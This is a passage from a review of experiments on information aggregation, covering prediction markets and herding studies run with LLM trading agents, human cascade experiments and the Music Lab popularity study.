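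Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable security converges to the security's true value in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader could gain by changing only their own. This holds for any starting beliefs and any opening price, whether or not traders plan ahead. If the price settled while the security's true value was still in doubt, some trader might hold evidence that the price was wrong. That trader could expect to profit by moving the price, so the traders' strategies would not be an equilibrium. For any non-separable security, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium for which the price does not converge to the true value.

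All four of Galanis's securities are separable. One way to prove this for the Very Hard case is to have each trader vote −1 if both of their two facts are true, −10 if both are false, and +4 if only one is true.

| True facts | Votes | Total | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | No |
| Two | −1, +4, +4 | +7 | Yes |
| One | −10, +4, +4 | −2 | No |
| None | −10, −10, −10 | −30 | No |

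The total is positive exactly when the answer is yes. Ostrovsky showed that a security is separable if and only if traders' information can produce votes like these for every possible price. The table also shows that the agents had all the information they needed and a very simple procedure could have combined it.

The theorem assumes unlimited trading rounds, but this is a minor problem here. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan proved in *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) that short-sighted traders aggregate information about a separable security in a finite number of rounds, and three rounds are enough in these four cases.

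The assumption that traders reason flawlessly matters much more, and even careful people may not behave as the theorem requires. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) showed that markets for separable securities can fail to aggregate information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity, and that the opening price can then affect the result. The paper's experiment with prediction markets confirmed both.

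### What the agents did in January

Galanis used eight models, from the small open-weight gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the twelve teams consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four were mixed. The markets varied in difficulty, length, opening price (0.30, 0.50 or 0.70), whether agents could post comments, and whether they were prompted to maximize profit in the current round or over all rounds. These settings gave 144 combinations, or 1,728 markets across the twelve teams. A coding error added 44 more, for a total of 1,772.

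The median market gave the right answer a probability of nearly 1 in the Easy and Medium cases, 0.73 in the Hard case and 0.5 in the Very Hard case. But some markets were confidently wrong, which Galanis defined as having a final price more than 0.9 away from the truth. These made up 5.8% of Easy markets, 15.2% of Medium, 26.4% of Hard and 30.3% of Very Hard ones.

Galanis concludes that the agents could reason about one other trader's signal but could not combine several. The overall pattern fits, but weak reasoning about others can't be the whole explanation, because some agents in the Medium markets failed to act on what they had been told. In those markets, Trader 3 knows the answer outright and always trades last, with £1,000 that was enough to move the price almost to 0 from any level. Even so, about 9% of the three-round Medium markets ended at a price that implied near-certainty in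 the wrong answer.

Some successes may also not reflect skill, because each case always used the same set of true facts. A team that habitually bought *yes* would look skilled in the Easy and Hard cases. The teams with the lowest scores on a general index of model ability drifted towards 0.75 in both the Hard and Very Hard cases, although the answer was *yes* only in the Hard case. Galanis attributes their apparent success there to noisy trading. Varying the facts within each case would have made the results easier to interpret.

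The published transcript, from an Easy market, is another example. After trader 1's mistaken purchase, traders 2 and 3 each bought 500 more *yes* shares at a price of 1.00. In round 4, trader 1, whose belief was still 0.75, wrote that the others might have had good news, or might be "over-confident based on my large initial buy signal". It then held its shares without deciding which was true. The answer happened to be yes, so the price was right.

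About a quarter of the markets in the Hard case ended confidently wrong, with prices below 0.1. Each trader knows that one fact is true, so no trader's own evidence supports a price below 0.25, and their combined evidence proves that the answer is yes. One plausible cause is that agents read the direction of a trade and ignored the price at which it stopped. All three opening prices are above 0.25, so trader 1 has to buy *no* shares even though its news about A is good. Another trader who takes this purchase as bad news will conclude that A is false and push the price to 0.

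The gap in the prompt's list of trades could make this mistake more likely. When the price is 0.50, buying a quarter of the *no* shares a trader can afford lowers it to about 0.06, close to where trader 1 would put it if A were false. Galanis did not test this explanation, but it should be possible to check because the replication files contain every trade and message.

The agents lost £46 per market on average, when correct short-sighted trading would have earned them £25. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit. Teams with higher ability scores had fewer disasters, but their median market was no more accurate.

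### Chat, more rounds and feedback made little difference

Galanis measured accuracy by the logarithmic error, which is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's final price. The error is 0 for a perfect price, 0.69 for a price of 0.5, and about 34.5 at the maximum.

Allowing public comments changed the average error by only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 0.8. Any team could have solved its puzzle by stating the facts honestly, but the agents mostly kept their facts to themselves. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private notes, and were often uninformative. For example, Trader 3 in the published transcript wrote, "My analysis indicates a substantial likelihood of success." In Oechssler and colleagues' human markets, by contrast, chat was associated with far fewer bubbles.

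Withholding information can be sensible while a trader still hopes to profit from it later, but a trader on its last turn has no such reason. Traders 1 and 2 revealed little or nothing more on their last turns. Honesty rose instead in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which correspond to the three market lengths used in the experiment. It rose in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where the agent trading in that round still had another turn. Galanis takes this as evidence that the agents did not plan backwards from the end.

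Ostrovsky's theorem also implies that chat should make no difference, but for a different reason. Traders who reason perfectly would reach the right price without it. These agents often missed the right price, so the result doesn't support the theorem. It also doesn't show that honest communication would be useless.

Longer markets were no more accurate on average, although the experiment could detect only fairly large effects, of about 2 units. Telling agents to think about future rounds also had no detectable effect. This null result is informative about the typical market in the Very Hard case, where the test was sensitive enough, but not in the Hard case.

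To test feedback, Galanis ran another 1,728 markets in which the prompt included findings from the first wave. Accuracy did not improve, but the agents became more secretive. The findings were general, for example that the third trader earns the most and that comments don't affect accuracy. None of them explained how to read a price, so there was little reason to expect them to help. Feedback on an agent's own mistakes might work better.

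The opening price had no clear effect on average. But in the Very Hard case, the worst fifth of markets did worse when they opened at 0.30, even though that is nearer the correct final price of 0. This, too, could be because traders read the direction of a price change instead of the price level. From 0.30, trader 1 has to buy *yes* shares to reach 0.5, and a trader watching may mistake that for evidence in favour of *yes*.

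### Stronger models stop at 0.5

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three teams each consisted of copies of a single model, and the fourth had one of each model. In the table, "right" means the final price was within 0.1 of the truth, and "undecided" means it was within 0.1 of 0.5. The table omits markets that were not right, undecided or confidently wrong.

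| Case | Right, January | Right, April | Undecided, January | Undecided, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The basic mistakes in the Medium case disappeared, so the April models reliably acted on their own information. In the Very Hard case they were right no more often than the January models, but two thirds of their markets ended near 0.5, and confident errors fell from 30.3% to 10.4%. The four most capable January teams had already shown a similar pattern, with 56.2% of their markets undecided and 9.0% confidently wrong. In the Hard case, though, the April models made confident errors slightly more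 often than those four teams, at 18.8% compared with 16.0%.

In the Very Hard case, each trader's own two facts leave the answer at exactly 50%, so the prior-information prediction is a price of 0.5. The typical April market, at that price, looks as if its agents used their own evidence correctly but learned nothing from one another. Galanis points out that this is fairly harmless for the traders but doesn't help anyone who consults the price to find the answer.

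Stopping at 0.5 might also be a reasonable response to unreliable partners. Trader 3 can conclude from the unchanged price that C is true only if trader 2 would have reacted correctly to C being false. If trader 3 assigns probability *s* to that reaction, and assumes trader 2 would otherwise have left the price alone, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 / (2 − *s*) that C is true. If *s* is one third, that probability is 60% and the right price for *yes* is 0.40, which still counts as undecided. For the right price to be 0.10, trader 3 would have to be 89% sure that trader 2 would have reacted correctly.

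Traders in the first wave couldn't tell from their prompts which models the others were, so some caution made sense, but that caution probably doesn't explain most of the undecided markets. Trader 2 has to make a similar inference in the Easy case, and about 81% of April's Easy markets ended near the right answer. With *s* at 81%, trader 3 should move the price to about 0.16. A cleaner test would be to tell the agent that the other traders are programs that always reason correctly.

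### Human limits

People also struggle with this kind of reasoning. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, estimated from people's choices in a set of games that 93% were rational and 71% also believed others were rational. Only 44% also believed that others believed this, and 22% went at least one step further. Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the "Dirty Faces" Game*, studied a laboratory version of the puzzle behind the Very Hard case. According to Galanis, almost everyone behaved as theory predicts in the simplest version, but far fewer did when the puzzle took more steps of reasoning.

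Such results can understate people's ability, because someone who reasons perfectly may doubt that others do. Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, used a computerized dirty faces game to remove this doubt, and found that people managed two to three steps of reasoning on average.

Galanis describes the agents' limit as close to the human one. This seems a fair rough comparison, but no people traded in these markets, and the human studies measured individuals in different games. A market can fail because one of its three traders makes a mistake, so it may fail more often than traders tested alone. The comparison also applies only to models released by April 2026, and later ones may well do better.

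### The test that nobody seems to have run

All of these agents knew that every trader had real information and which facts it concerned, so none had to work out whether the others knew anything. Their confident errors were cases of spurious consensus, but they were therefore failures of aggregation rather than mirages.

A related experiment with GPT-5.1 agents comes no closer to answering that question, because the buyers in it were also dealing with someone who really did know more. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets in which the seller is an expert who knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. The AI buyers looked mainly at how high prices were and gave too little attention to the incentives that the sellers' markups created, which left them open to exploitation.

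A limited search found no experiment that put LLM agents in a market where insiders may be absent, as Camerer and Weigelt did with people, and the existing evidence doesn't settle what would happen. The undecided April markets suggest that their agents learned little from other traders, and LLM agents in the Federal Reserve's herding experiments relied mostly on their own information. Such agents should produce few mirages, but agents that take any purchase as good news, as some of Galanis's may have done, should produce many.

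The experiment would be fairly easy to design. It could copy Morone and Nuzzo's set-up, with an asset that pays 10 or 20 and insiders in about half of the periods, at odds that everyone knows. After every trade, each trader would privately state how likely it is that insiders are present and how likely it is that the asset will pay 20. These estimates are needed because prices alone can't show whether a trader who buys at 18 thinks insiders are present or hopes to resell at 19.

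Human and AI groups would need the same instructions, payoffs and trading rules. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, have already compared the two in this way, in markets designed to study bubbles. A few details would need care with AI agents:

- **Random orders.** Uninformed agents might all decline to trade at 15, and then no false alarm could start. The experimenters could add random orders at a rate that everyone knows. They could then calculate the correct valuation after each trade and separate bad reasoning from bad luck.
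- **Speed.** Agents that trade in a fixed order can't spot insiders by their speed, as Camerer and Weigelt's traders did, so some of the markets should let them choose when to act.
- **Memory.** People in those markets improved with experience. An LLM agent begins each period afresh unless its prompt contains a record of earlier ones, so the experimenters should run it both with and without that record.

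If mirages formed in 10% of periods without insiders in one population and 30% in the other, about 60 such periods from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Periods with the same traders are not independent, so each population's 60 periods should ideally come from 60 separate groups. Sixty groups is a small number for AI agents, since Galanis ran thousands of markets, but recruiting 60 groups of people would be expensive.

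## Following earlier choices instead of one's own evidence

A group can be confidently wrong even when its members know that everyone has real information. In an information cascade, every member has evidence and may reason about it perfectly, but most of that evidence never reaches the others. Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explained how this happens, the latter group in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

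### Four farmers and a new seed

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A farmer can expect to profit from planting if the seed is more likely to be good than bad. Each farmer runs a private test that gives the right answer two thirds of the time. Everyone can see who has planted so far, but not the others' test results. A farmer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

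1. Farmer A has only a test to go on and follows it. If A plants, everyone can tell that the test was good, so the odds that the seed is good are 2 to 1.
2. Farmer B sees A plant. If B's own test is good, B plants too. If it is bad, the two tests cancel out and B tosses a coin. B therefore plants with probability 5/6 if the seed is good and 2/3 if it is bad, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. After two plantings the odds are 2.5 to 1.
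3. Farmer C sees both plantings. A bad test would halve the odds to 1.25 to 1, which still favors planting. C plants whatever the test shows.
4. Farmer D knows this, so C's choice adds no evidence. D faces the same 2.5 to 1 as C did and also plants regardless, as does everyone after D.

If A plants and B does not, B's test must have been bad. The evidence is then balanced again, so C decides as if first in line. Two refusals in a row start a cascade of refusals in the same way.

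If the seed is bad, A gets a misleading test result and plants with probability 1/3. B then plants with probability 2/3, so a wrong cascade begins after two farmers with probability 2/9. A correct cascade begins with probability 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the two farmers choose differently and the process restarts with the next pair. Overall, 2/7 of cascades are wrong, or about 29%.

If a hundred farmers all plant, their choices therefore justify only 5/7 (71%) confidence, while Farmer A alone was already right 67% of the time. If the farmers had published their test results instead, the majority of a hundred tests would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

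The coin toss is an assumption that somewhat affects the results. If a torn farmer follows the private test instead, B's choice reveals B's test, two plantings justify 80% confidence, and a fifth of cascades are wrong. Better tests reduce wrong cascades more than this change does. With 90% accuracy and coin tosses, about 6% of cascades are wrong. Noisier tests delay a cascade only briefly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the chance that none has started after ten people is below 0.1%, even when the signals are barely better than guesses.

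Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues were mainly interested in this fragility because they wanted to explain fads as well as conformity. Suppose that after a hundred plantings somebody publishes a bad result from one more test, no more accurate than the farmers' own. The odds fall from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1. A farmer whose private test is also bad now has odds of 0.63:1 and refuses to plant. One new public test has made farmers use their own evidence again, although a hundred plantings seemed to outweigh it.

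All the tests in this example are equally strong, so no farmer has a result strong enough to justify going against the crowd. If a few farmers had tests that were almost never wrong, they would sometimes go against it, and their neighbors would have good reason to pay attention. Theorists are still working out exactly when this keeps the group from settling on the wrong choice. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) examines whether private signals can give arbitrarily strong evidence that an action is a mistake, and shows that the outcome can also depend on what everyone believed at the start.

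### Balls from an urn

Anderson and Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), with urns in place of seeds. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it was. Each correct guess earned $2. The early guesses made a cascade rational in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them (73%).

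This result is weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning than it appears, because in this design someone who counts the guesses, adds their own ball and goes with the majority will usually make the same choices as someone who applies Bayes' rule. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people apply Bayes' rule and found little sign that they do. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. In a larger repetition with 227 people, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, found that fewer than 10% of participants could make the required deductions.

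*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments, which gave enough decisions to estimate which choice paid best in each situation, given how other participants actually behaved. When it paid to follow others against one's own signal, most participants failed to do so. Participants in those situations earned 53% of what was possible, according to an earlier version of the paper (2008). The average participant switched only when the odds that their signal was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

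This stubbornness hurts the person but helps everyone behind them. If all the farmers apply the 2 to 1 threshold and know that the others do, B always follows the private test, so two plantings give odds of 4 to 1. A bad test then leaves C at exactly 2 to 1, which isn't enough for C to go against the test, so C's choice is informative too. A cascade can start only once one choice leads the other by three. The odds are then 8 to 1, so the cascade is right 89% of the time.

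Researchers still disagree about how stubbornly people stick to their own signals. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the prior odds and signal quality from the data, although the experimenters had announced both, and that this could make sensible behavior look irrational. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites later work in which people overweighted their own signal less than first reported, and a 2022 study in which they overweighted it only when it conflicted with others' choices. But conflict is the only case that matters for cascades, so the 2022 finding does little to weaken the point that people overweight their own signals.

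### Why a moving price usually stops this

The farmers all pay the same price for the seed. In a market, early purchases raise the price of the next one, which changes the result.

In the $100 ticket example from the beginning, each trader's tip is right 70% of the time. After two traders follow their tips and buy, the ticket is worth $84. If it still cost $50, a third trader should buy even with a bad tip, which lowers the value only to $70. But if a market maker, who quotes a price and trades with everyone, has also seen the two purchases and now quotes $84, the trader with the bad tip should sell. A trader with a good tip values the ticket at $93 and should buy.

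If the price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed, a trader with a good tip will always value the asset above the price, and one with a bad tip will always value it below. Each trade then reveals another tip, so no cascade can start. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that price adjustment prevents herding as long as traders are uncertain only about whether the news is good or bad.

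Herding returns under event uncertainty, the condition that also permits mirages, but a different party is in doubt. In a mirage, uninformed traders are unsure whether anyone knows anything. In herding, an informed trader has received a tip and so knows there is news, but the market maker can't tell whether there is any and therefore moves the price too little.

Suppose there is a 15% chance of news that makes an asset worth either 0 or 100, and otherwise it stays at 50. If there is news, 95% of traders receive a tip that is right 70% of the time. Everyone else buys, sells or does nothing at random. The market maker doesn't know whether there is news, so it gives each order about a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader. The informed traders know there is news, so they know the chance is 95%.

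| Purchases minus sales so far | Price | Value with a bad tip | Value with a good tip | Best action with a bad tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 70 | Sell |
| 1 | 54 | 49 | 84 | Sell |
| 2 | 58 | 69 | 92 | Buy |
| 3 | 62 | 83 | 96 | Buy |

Once purchases outnumber sales by two, an informed trader should buy regardless of their own tip. The last row assumes that all the earlier traders followed their tips. If the third purchase came from someone who was already herding, it adds no information and the value with a bad tip stays at 69, but buying is still right. The price continues to rise slowly as orders arrive, and it can eventually rise far enough for private tips to affect decisions again.

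Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort the price, because the market accounts for how little information herd trades carry. They got serious mispricing only by adding a third kind of uncertainty, about the quality of traders' information, and even then the mispricing was short-lived. So a market full of imitators can still have a reasonable price, a protection the farmers did not have.

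### Thirty-two professionals in London

*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2009) tested these predictions on 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. The participants traded an asset in four groups of eight, at prices a computer set using Bayes' rule. A white signal meant a 70% chance that the asset was worth 100, and a blue signal meant a 70% chance that it was worth nothing.

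Most experiments record only what a person did with the signal they received. Someone who buys after a white signal, which favors buying, could then be either herding or sensibly following the signal. Cipriani and Guarino asked every participant, before each trade, what they would do with a white signal and what they would do with a blue one. The computer then picked one person, revealed that person's signal and carried out the matching decision. Someone who answers "buy" to both questions is clearly ignoring the signal, which is called cascade trading. Cascade trading is herding if it goes with the majority of earlier trades and contrarian if it goes against that majority.

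Each group traded under two sets of conditions. In one, all traders were informed and the market maker knew it, so they should always have followed their signals. The other included the event uncertainty described in the table above.

Cipriani and Guarino found little herding when everybody was informed, as theory predicts, but some of the professionals traded against the crowd, which theory does not explain. Under event uncertainty there was more herding, though still less than theory predicts, and the trading against the crowd disappeared. Like the people in the urn experiments, the professionals were reluctant to follow other people's choices over their own evidence.

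### The same market with language models

The Federal Reserve experiments mentioned earlier repeated this one. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) replaced the professionals with agents built on four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each model played all 32 traders. The agents received much the same instructions as the professionals, answered the same two questions before every trade, and had a record of past trades and of their own earlier reasoning.

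In the main result, the agents followed their private signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascade trading made up 0% to 9% of the agents' decisions and "around 20%" of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI traders might cause fewer bubbles driven by herding.

A revised version (2026) has the same four models and the same headline, but its tables show how much the average conceals.

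| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI average | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 | Nova Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everybody informed: followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 37.1% | 97.7% | 38.3% |
| Everybody informed: cascade trading | 19.0% | 9.4% | 17.7% | 17.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Event uncertainty: followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |
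| Event uncertainty: cascade trading | 12.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When everybody was informed, two of the four models followed their signal less often than the professionals did. Those two mostly traded on one signal and sat out on the other, which Hansen and Lee call partially rational. The two Claude models engaged in cascade trading almost as often as the people, whose rate was around 20% in this half of the experiment and 12% under event uncertainty.

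All of the agents' cascade trading was contrarian rather than herding. Their explanations suggest why. One agent with a blue signal decided to buy at 15.52 after a run of sales. It reasoned that a blue signal leaves a 30% chance of 100, so the asset must be worth 30 and 15.52 was a bargain. But the price was low because several traders had sold, presumably on blue signals of their own, and the agent did not take their evidence into account.

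An agent that reasons like this has only two valuations, 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one. It will follow its signal while the price is between them, and trade against the market whatever its signal once the price moves outside that range. Two net purchases take the price to 84 when everybody is informed, but it would take six under event uncertainty because the price moves so slowly.

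This accounts for the jump from 61% to 97%. The agents seem to have made the same mistake in both halves of the experiment, but under event uncertainty, the more complicated condition, the price stayed in the range where the mistake looks sensible. "Rational" in Hansen and Lee's tables means only that an agent followed its own signal, whether or not that was profitable.

Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify all the written explanations. In about 63% of them, the model calculated the asset's value from its signal alone. That share was over 99% for the two Claude models under event uncertainty. Llama 3 rarely calculated the value this way and mentioned past trades more often than the other models, yet it also nearly always followed its signal. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that an LLM's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, though the two were consistent in most cases here.

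Most other changes to the set-up made little difference. The agents behaved similarly when Hansen and Lee made the currency worthless or extremely valuable, or told the agents to act like a human driven partly by greed and fear.

### Event uncertainty, and how close it comes to a mirage

Herding was the best decision about 37% of the time under event uncertainty, but the agents never herded. At a price of 62, after four purchases and one sale, Claude 3.7 planned to sell if its signal was blue because it valued the asset at 30. Hansen and Lee calculated that the asset was worth 83.

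The human professionals also herded too little, though unlike the agents they did sometimes herd. Hansen and Lee estimate that herding was the best choice in about 40% of the professionals' decisions, but that the professionals made that choice in only 4% of their decisions. In another 2%, they herded when it didn't pay. These figures are rough, because Cipriani and Guarino did not publish everything needed to calculate them and Hansen and Lee filled the gap with simulations. The simulations also imply that 2.4% of the decisions were contrarian, whereas Cipriani and Guarino reported that contrarian trading had vanished.

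The agents' perfect score doesn't show that they are immune to mirages, because the experiment included no markets without news in which they could have been fooled. The chance of no news was nominally 85%, but Cipriani and Guarino ran every round as if news had arrived, and so did Hansen and Lee. The agents weren't told that the asset might stay at 50. They were told that it was worth 0 or 100, and that the market maker would set prices as if it were probably dealing with uninformed traders, so they never had to ask whether the others knew anything.

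Every agent also had a signal, unlike anyone fooled by a mirage. An agent without one might apply the same crude method, valuing the asset at 50 and selling whenever the price rose, and mirages would then end quickly. Or it might start paying attention to the order flow because it had no other information.

Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50, which put the agents in much the same position as the farmers. In theory, the agents should have herded whenever the numbers of purchases and sales differed by two or more, which happened in 38% of decisions. They followed their own signal 99.7% of the time. A line of such agents would never form a cascade. Each agent would be right only 70% of the time, no matter how many had chosen before it, but an observer who counted their choices would get a very accurate answer.

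### Telling agents when to herd

A bank that used LLMs to trade would presumably try to make them more profitable. Hansen and Lee imitated this by adding a note on the theoretically optimal choice to the prompt before each decision. When that choice was to herd, the note stated that it was optimal to follow the herd and buy (or sell) regardless of the agent's signal. The experiment therefore tests whether agents take such advice, not whether they could work it out themselves when instructed to maximize profit.

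Under event uncertainty, profitable herding rose from nothing to 47% of decisions. Opportunities to herd also became more common, at 82%, because each agent that joined a herd made the next one's case for joining look stronger. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, and Nova Pro never did, despite the note. The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. (About 12% of decisions were cascade trades that went against the majority or came when there was no majority to follow, so the advice had some strange side effects.)

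Habits that benefit each trader make the market riskier. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 periods of trading by agents with these habits. In the typical market, prices reached the true value faster than with ordinary agents. But the average error never fell to zero, because a few markets herded on an early wrong signal and stayed there. After 100 periods, prices in three quarters of the markets were within 0.13 of the true value, but the worst was off by 99.99, the largest error possible. The average error did fall to zero when agents stuck to their own signals.

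The agents' tendency to ignore everyone else was a flaw, but it made the simulated market more reliable, much as farmers who stick to their own evidence help those who choose after them. A firm has no reason to keep its agents behaving this way if it costs the firm money.

### Red for good news

White and blue have no obvious association with an asset's value. Hansen and Lee tried green for good news and red for bad, and the results hardly changed. Then they swapped the two, so that red meant a 70% chance of the asset being worth 100. The instructions were still clear, so a trader who reads them should behave as before.

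Under event uncertainty, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%. In a quarter of all decisions, the agents did the opposite of what their signal implied, buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.5 was responsible for this because it got every decision backwards. Llama 3 restated the meaning of the colors correctly but still treated green as good news, and it began to herd. In one case it decided to buy at 99 on a bad signal, partly because the price was rising and others had bought. Nova Pro mostly coped, and Claude 3.7 behaved the same whatever the colors.

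At least one model followed the crowd after a trivial change of labels, so the low herding rate looks less like a stable trait. But the model with the strongest reasoning was unaffected, and all four models are now old, so the problem may have gone away. The 2026 version added no newer models to test whether it has.

### Experiments in which the models did listen

An experiment closer to the urn design gave quite different results. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In each trial, a model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, then chose between two options and stated its confidence. In the medical version, the patient had either appendicitis or diverticulitis. Vomiting was a clue that pointed to appendicitis with 66.7% accuracy, and the advisers were other clinicians,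 each of whom was also right 66.7% of the time.

The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight the models gave to each source. Bayes' rule prescribes a weight of 1, and a higher weight means that the model overreacted.

| Scenario | Accuracy of every clue and adviser | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser | Chose own clue when the evidence was balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
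| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The investment row is the best comparison with Hansen and Lee, whose signals were also right 70% of the time. The models leaned towards their own evidence in both experiments. In the investment task, they gave an adviser's decision most of the weight it deserved, whereas Hansen and Lee's agents acted as if past trades deserved almost none. The most likely reason for the difference is that the investment prompts stated how accurate each adviser was. A trading agent had to infer that a purchase probably meant a white signal, and many of Galanis's agents failed at the same kind of inference.

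At 55% accuracy, the models instead overweighted the advisers. The researchers interpret this as a shift under uncertainty from weighing evidence to yielding to something like social pressure. The evidence for this interpretation is weak because there are two simpler explanations.

The scenarios differed in subject matter as well as accuracy, so the models may defer more to legal experts than to investment analysts. Also, when the evidence is weak, slight overconfidence produces a large weight. When the evidence in the legal scenario justified 65% confidence, for example, the models reported 68% on average, which is about a quarter too high on the scale used for the weights. The last column of the table is harder to explain away, because there the models had to pick a side and more often picked the adviser's.

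The nine models gave human and AI advisers the same weight. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), which used different tasks, found instead that human experts influenced LLMs more than other LLMs did. Whether models discount advice from other models matters in practice, because a model that does so would be less likely to join a cascade of other models.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes a chain of agents that judge an application in turn and pass their assessments along. Neither the trading agents nor the nine models formed a real chain like this, in which each one could see the previous one's argument. In the 2026 chain, models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed with one another over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors, so the first agent's decision nearly always became the final one. Llama 3 70B, which almost never herded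 in Hansen and Lee's market, is in this size range.

Agreement alone doesn't prove copying, since similar models that read the same application may well reach the same verdict separately. The paper's test for a cascade also requires that earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the application does. Wording affected decisions too. When one agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents tended to treat it as a warning, and denials rose by 23% compared with neutral descriptions of the same data. Hansen and Lee's agents saw only a list of purchases and sales, so they had much less to persuade them.

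## Popularity counts and early leads in large groups of AI agents

A popularity count contains even less information than a list of trades, because it leaves out the order of the choices. It can still influence a large group's choices, because every agent that follows the count also adds to it.

Suppose two equally good songs start with one recommendation each, and each new listener recommends one of them with a probability equal to its share of the recommendations so far. If the first listener picks song A, the second picks A with probability 2/3. The shares swing widely at first and then settle, because one more recommendation hardly changes them once the total is large. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, and song A's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. In a fifth of such groups, one song ends up with more than 90% of the recommendations by luck.

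When there are dozens of songs, nobody listens to them all, so a popularity count can influence which songs people try as well as how they judge them. The influence on what people try may be enough by itself, since a song nobody tries can't win recommendations, however good it is.

### Eight histories of the same music chart

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested whether luck helps make a song a hit by running the same music market several times in parallel. In this experiment, known as Music Lab, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw no download counts. The rest each joined one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors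 to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with counts of zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a list with the most downloaded at the top. Visible download counts made the songs' success more unequal and made it vary more from world to world. Both effects were stronger with the ordered list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the others.

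In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Popularity counts affected which songs people tried, but not how likely they were to download a song once they had listened to it. People also clicked more often on songs near the top of the list, even when the order was random.

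The same analysis raises a doubt about the measure of quality. In the second experiment's independent group, how often people tried a song was almost unrelated to how often they downloaded it after listening. A song could therefore do well in that group partly because it had an attractive title.

### When an early lead corrects itself

If the worse option is popular early on, it may not stay popular. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019) gives a condition for its popularity to last. If a fraction *x* of past choices went to the worse option, it keeps its share only if the next person chooses it with probability at least *x*.

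In one of van de Rijt's examples, 15% of people would choose A over B without seeing any counts, but by chance 95% of the early choices are for A. If the next people give equal weight to their own preferences and the count, 55% of them choose A. This is well below 95%, so A's share falls. Later people then see a weaker signal and choose A even less often, until B takes the lead.

How long this takes depends on how much weight people give the count. If the weight is *w*, A's excess over its natural 15% shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^−(1−*w*), where *n* is the number of choices so far. If the misleading start lasted for the first 100 choices, B takes the overall lead after about 520 choices with a weight of 50%, and after about 390,000 with a weight of 90%. An experimenter who stopped after a few thousand choices would see the 50% group correct itself and might conclude that the 90% group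 never would.

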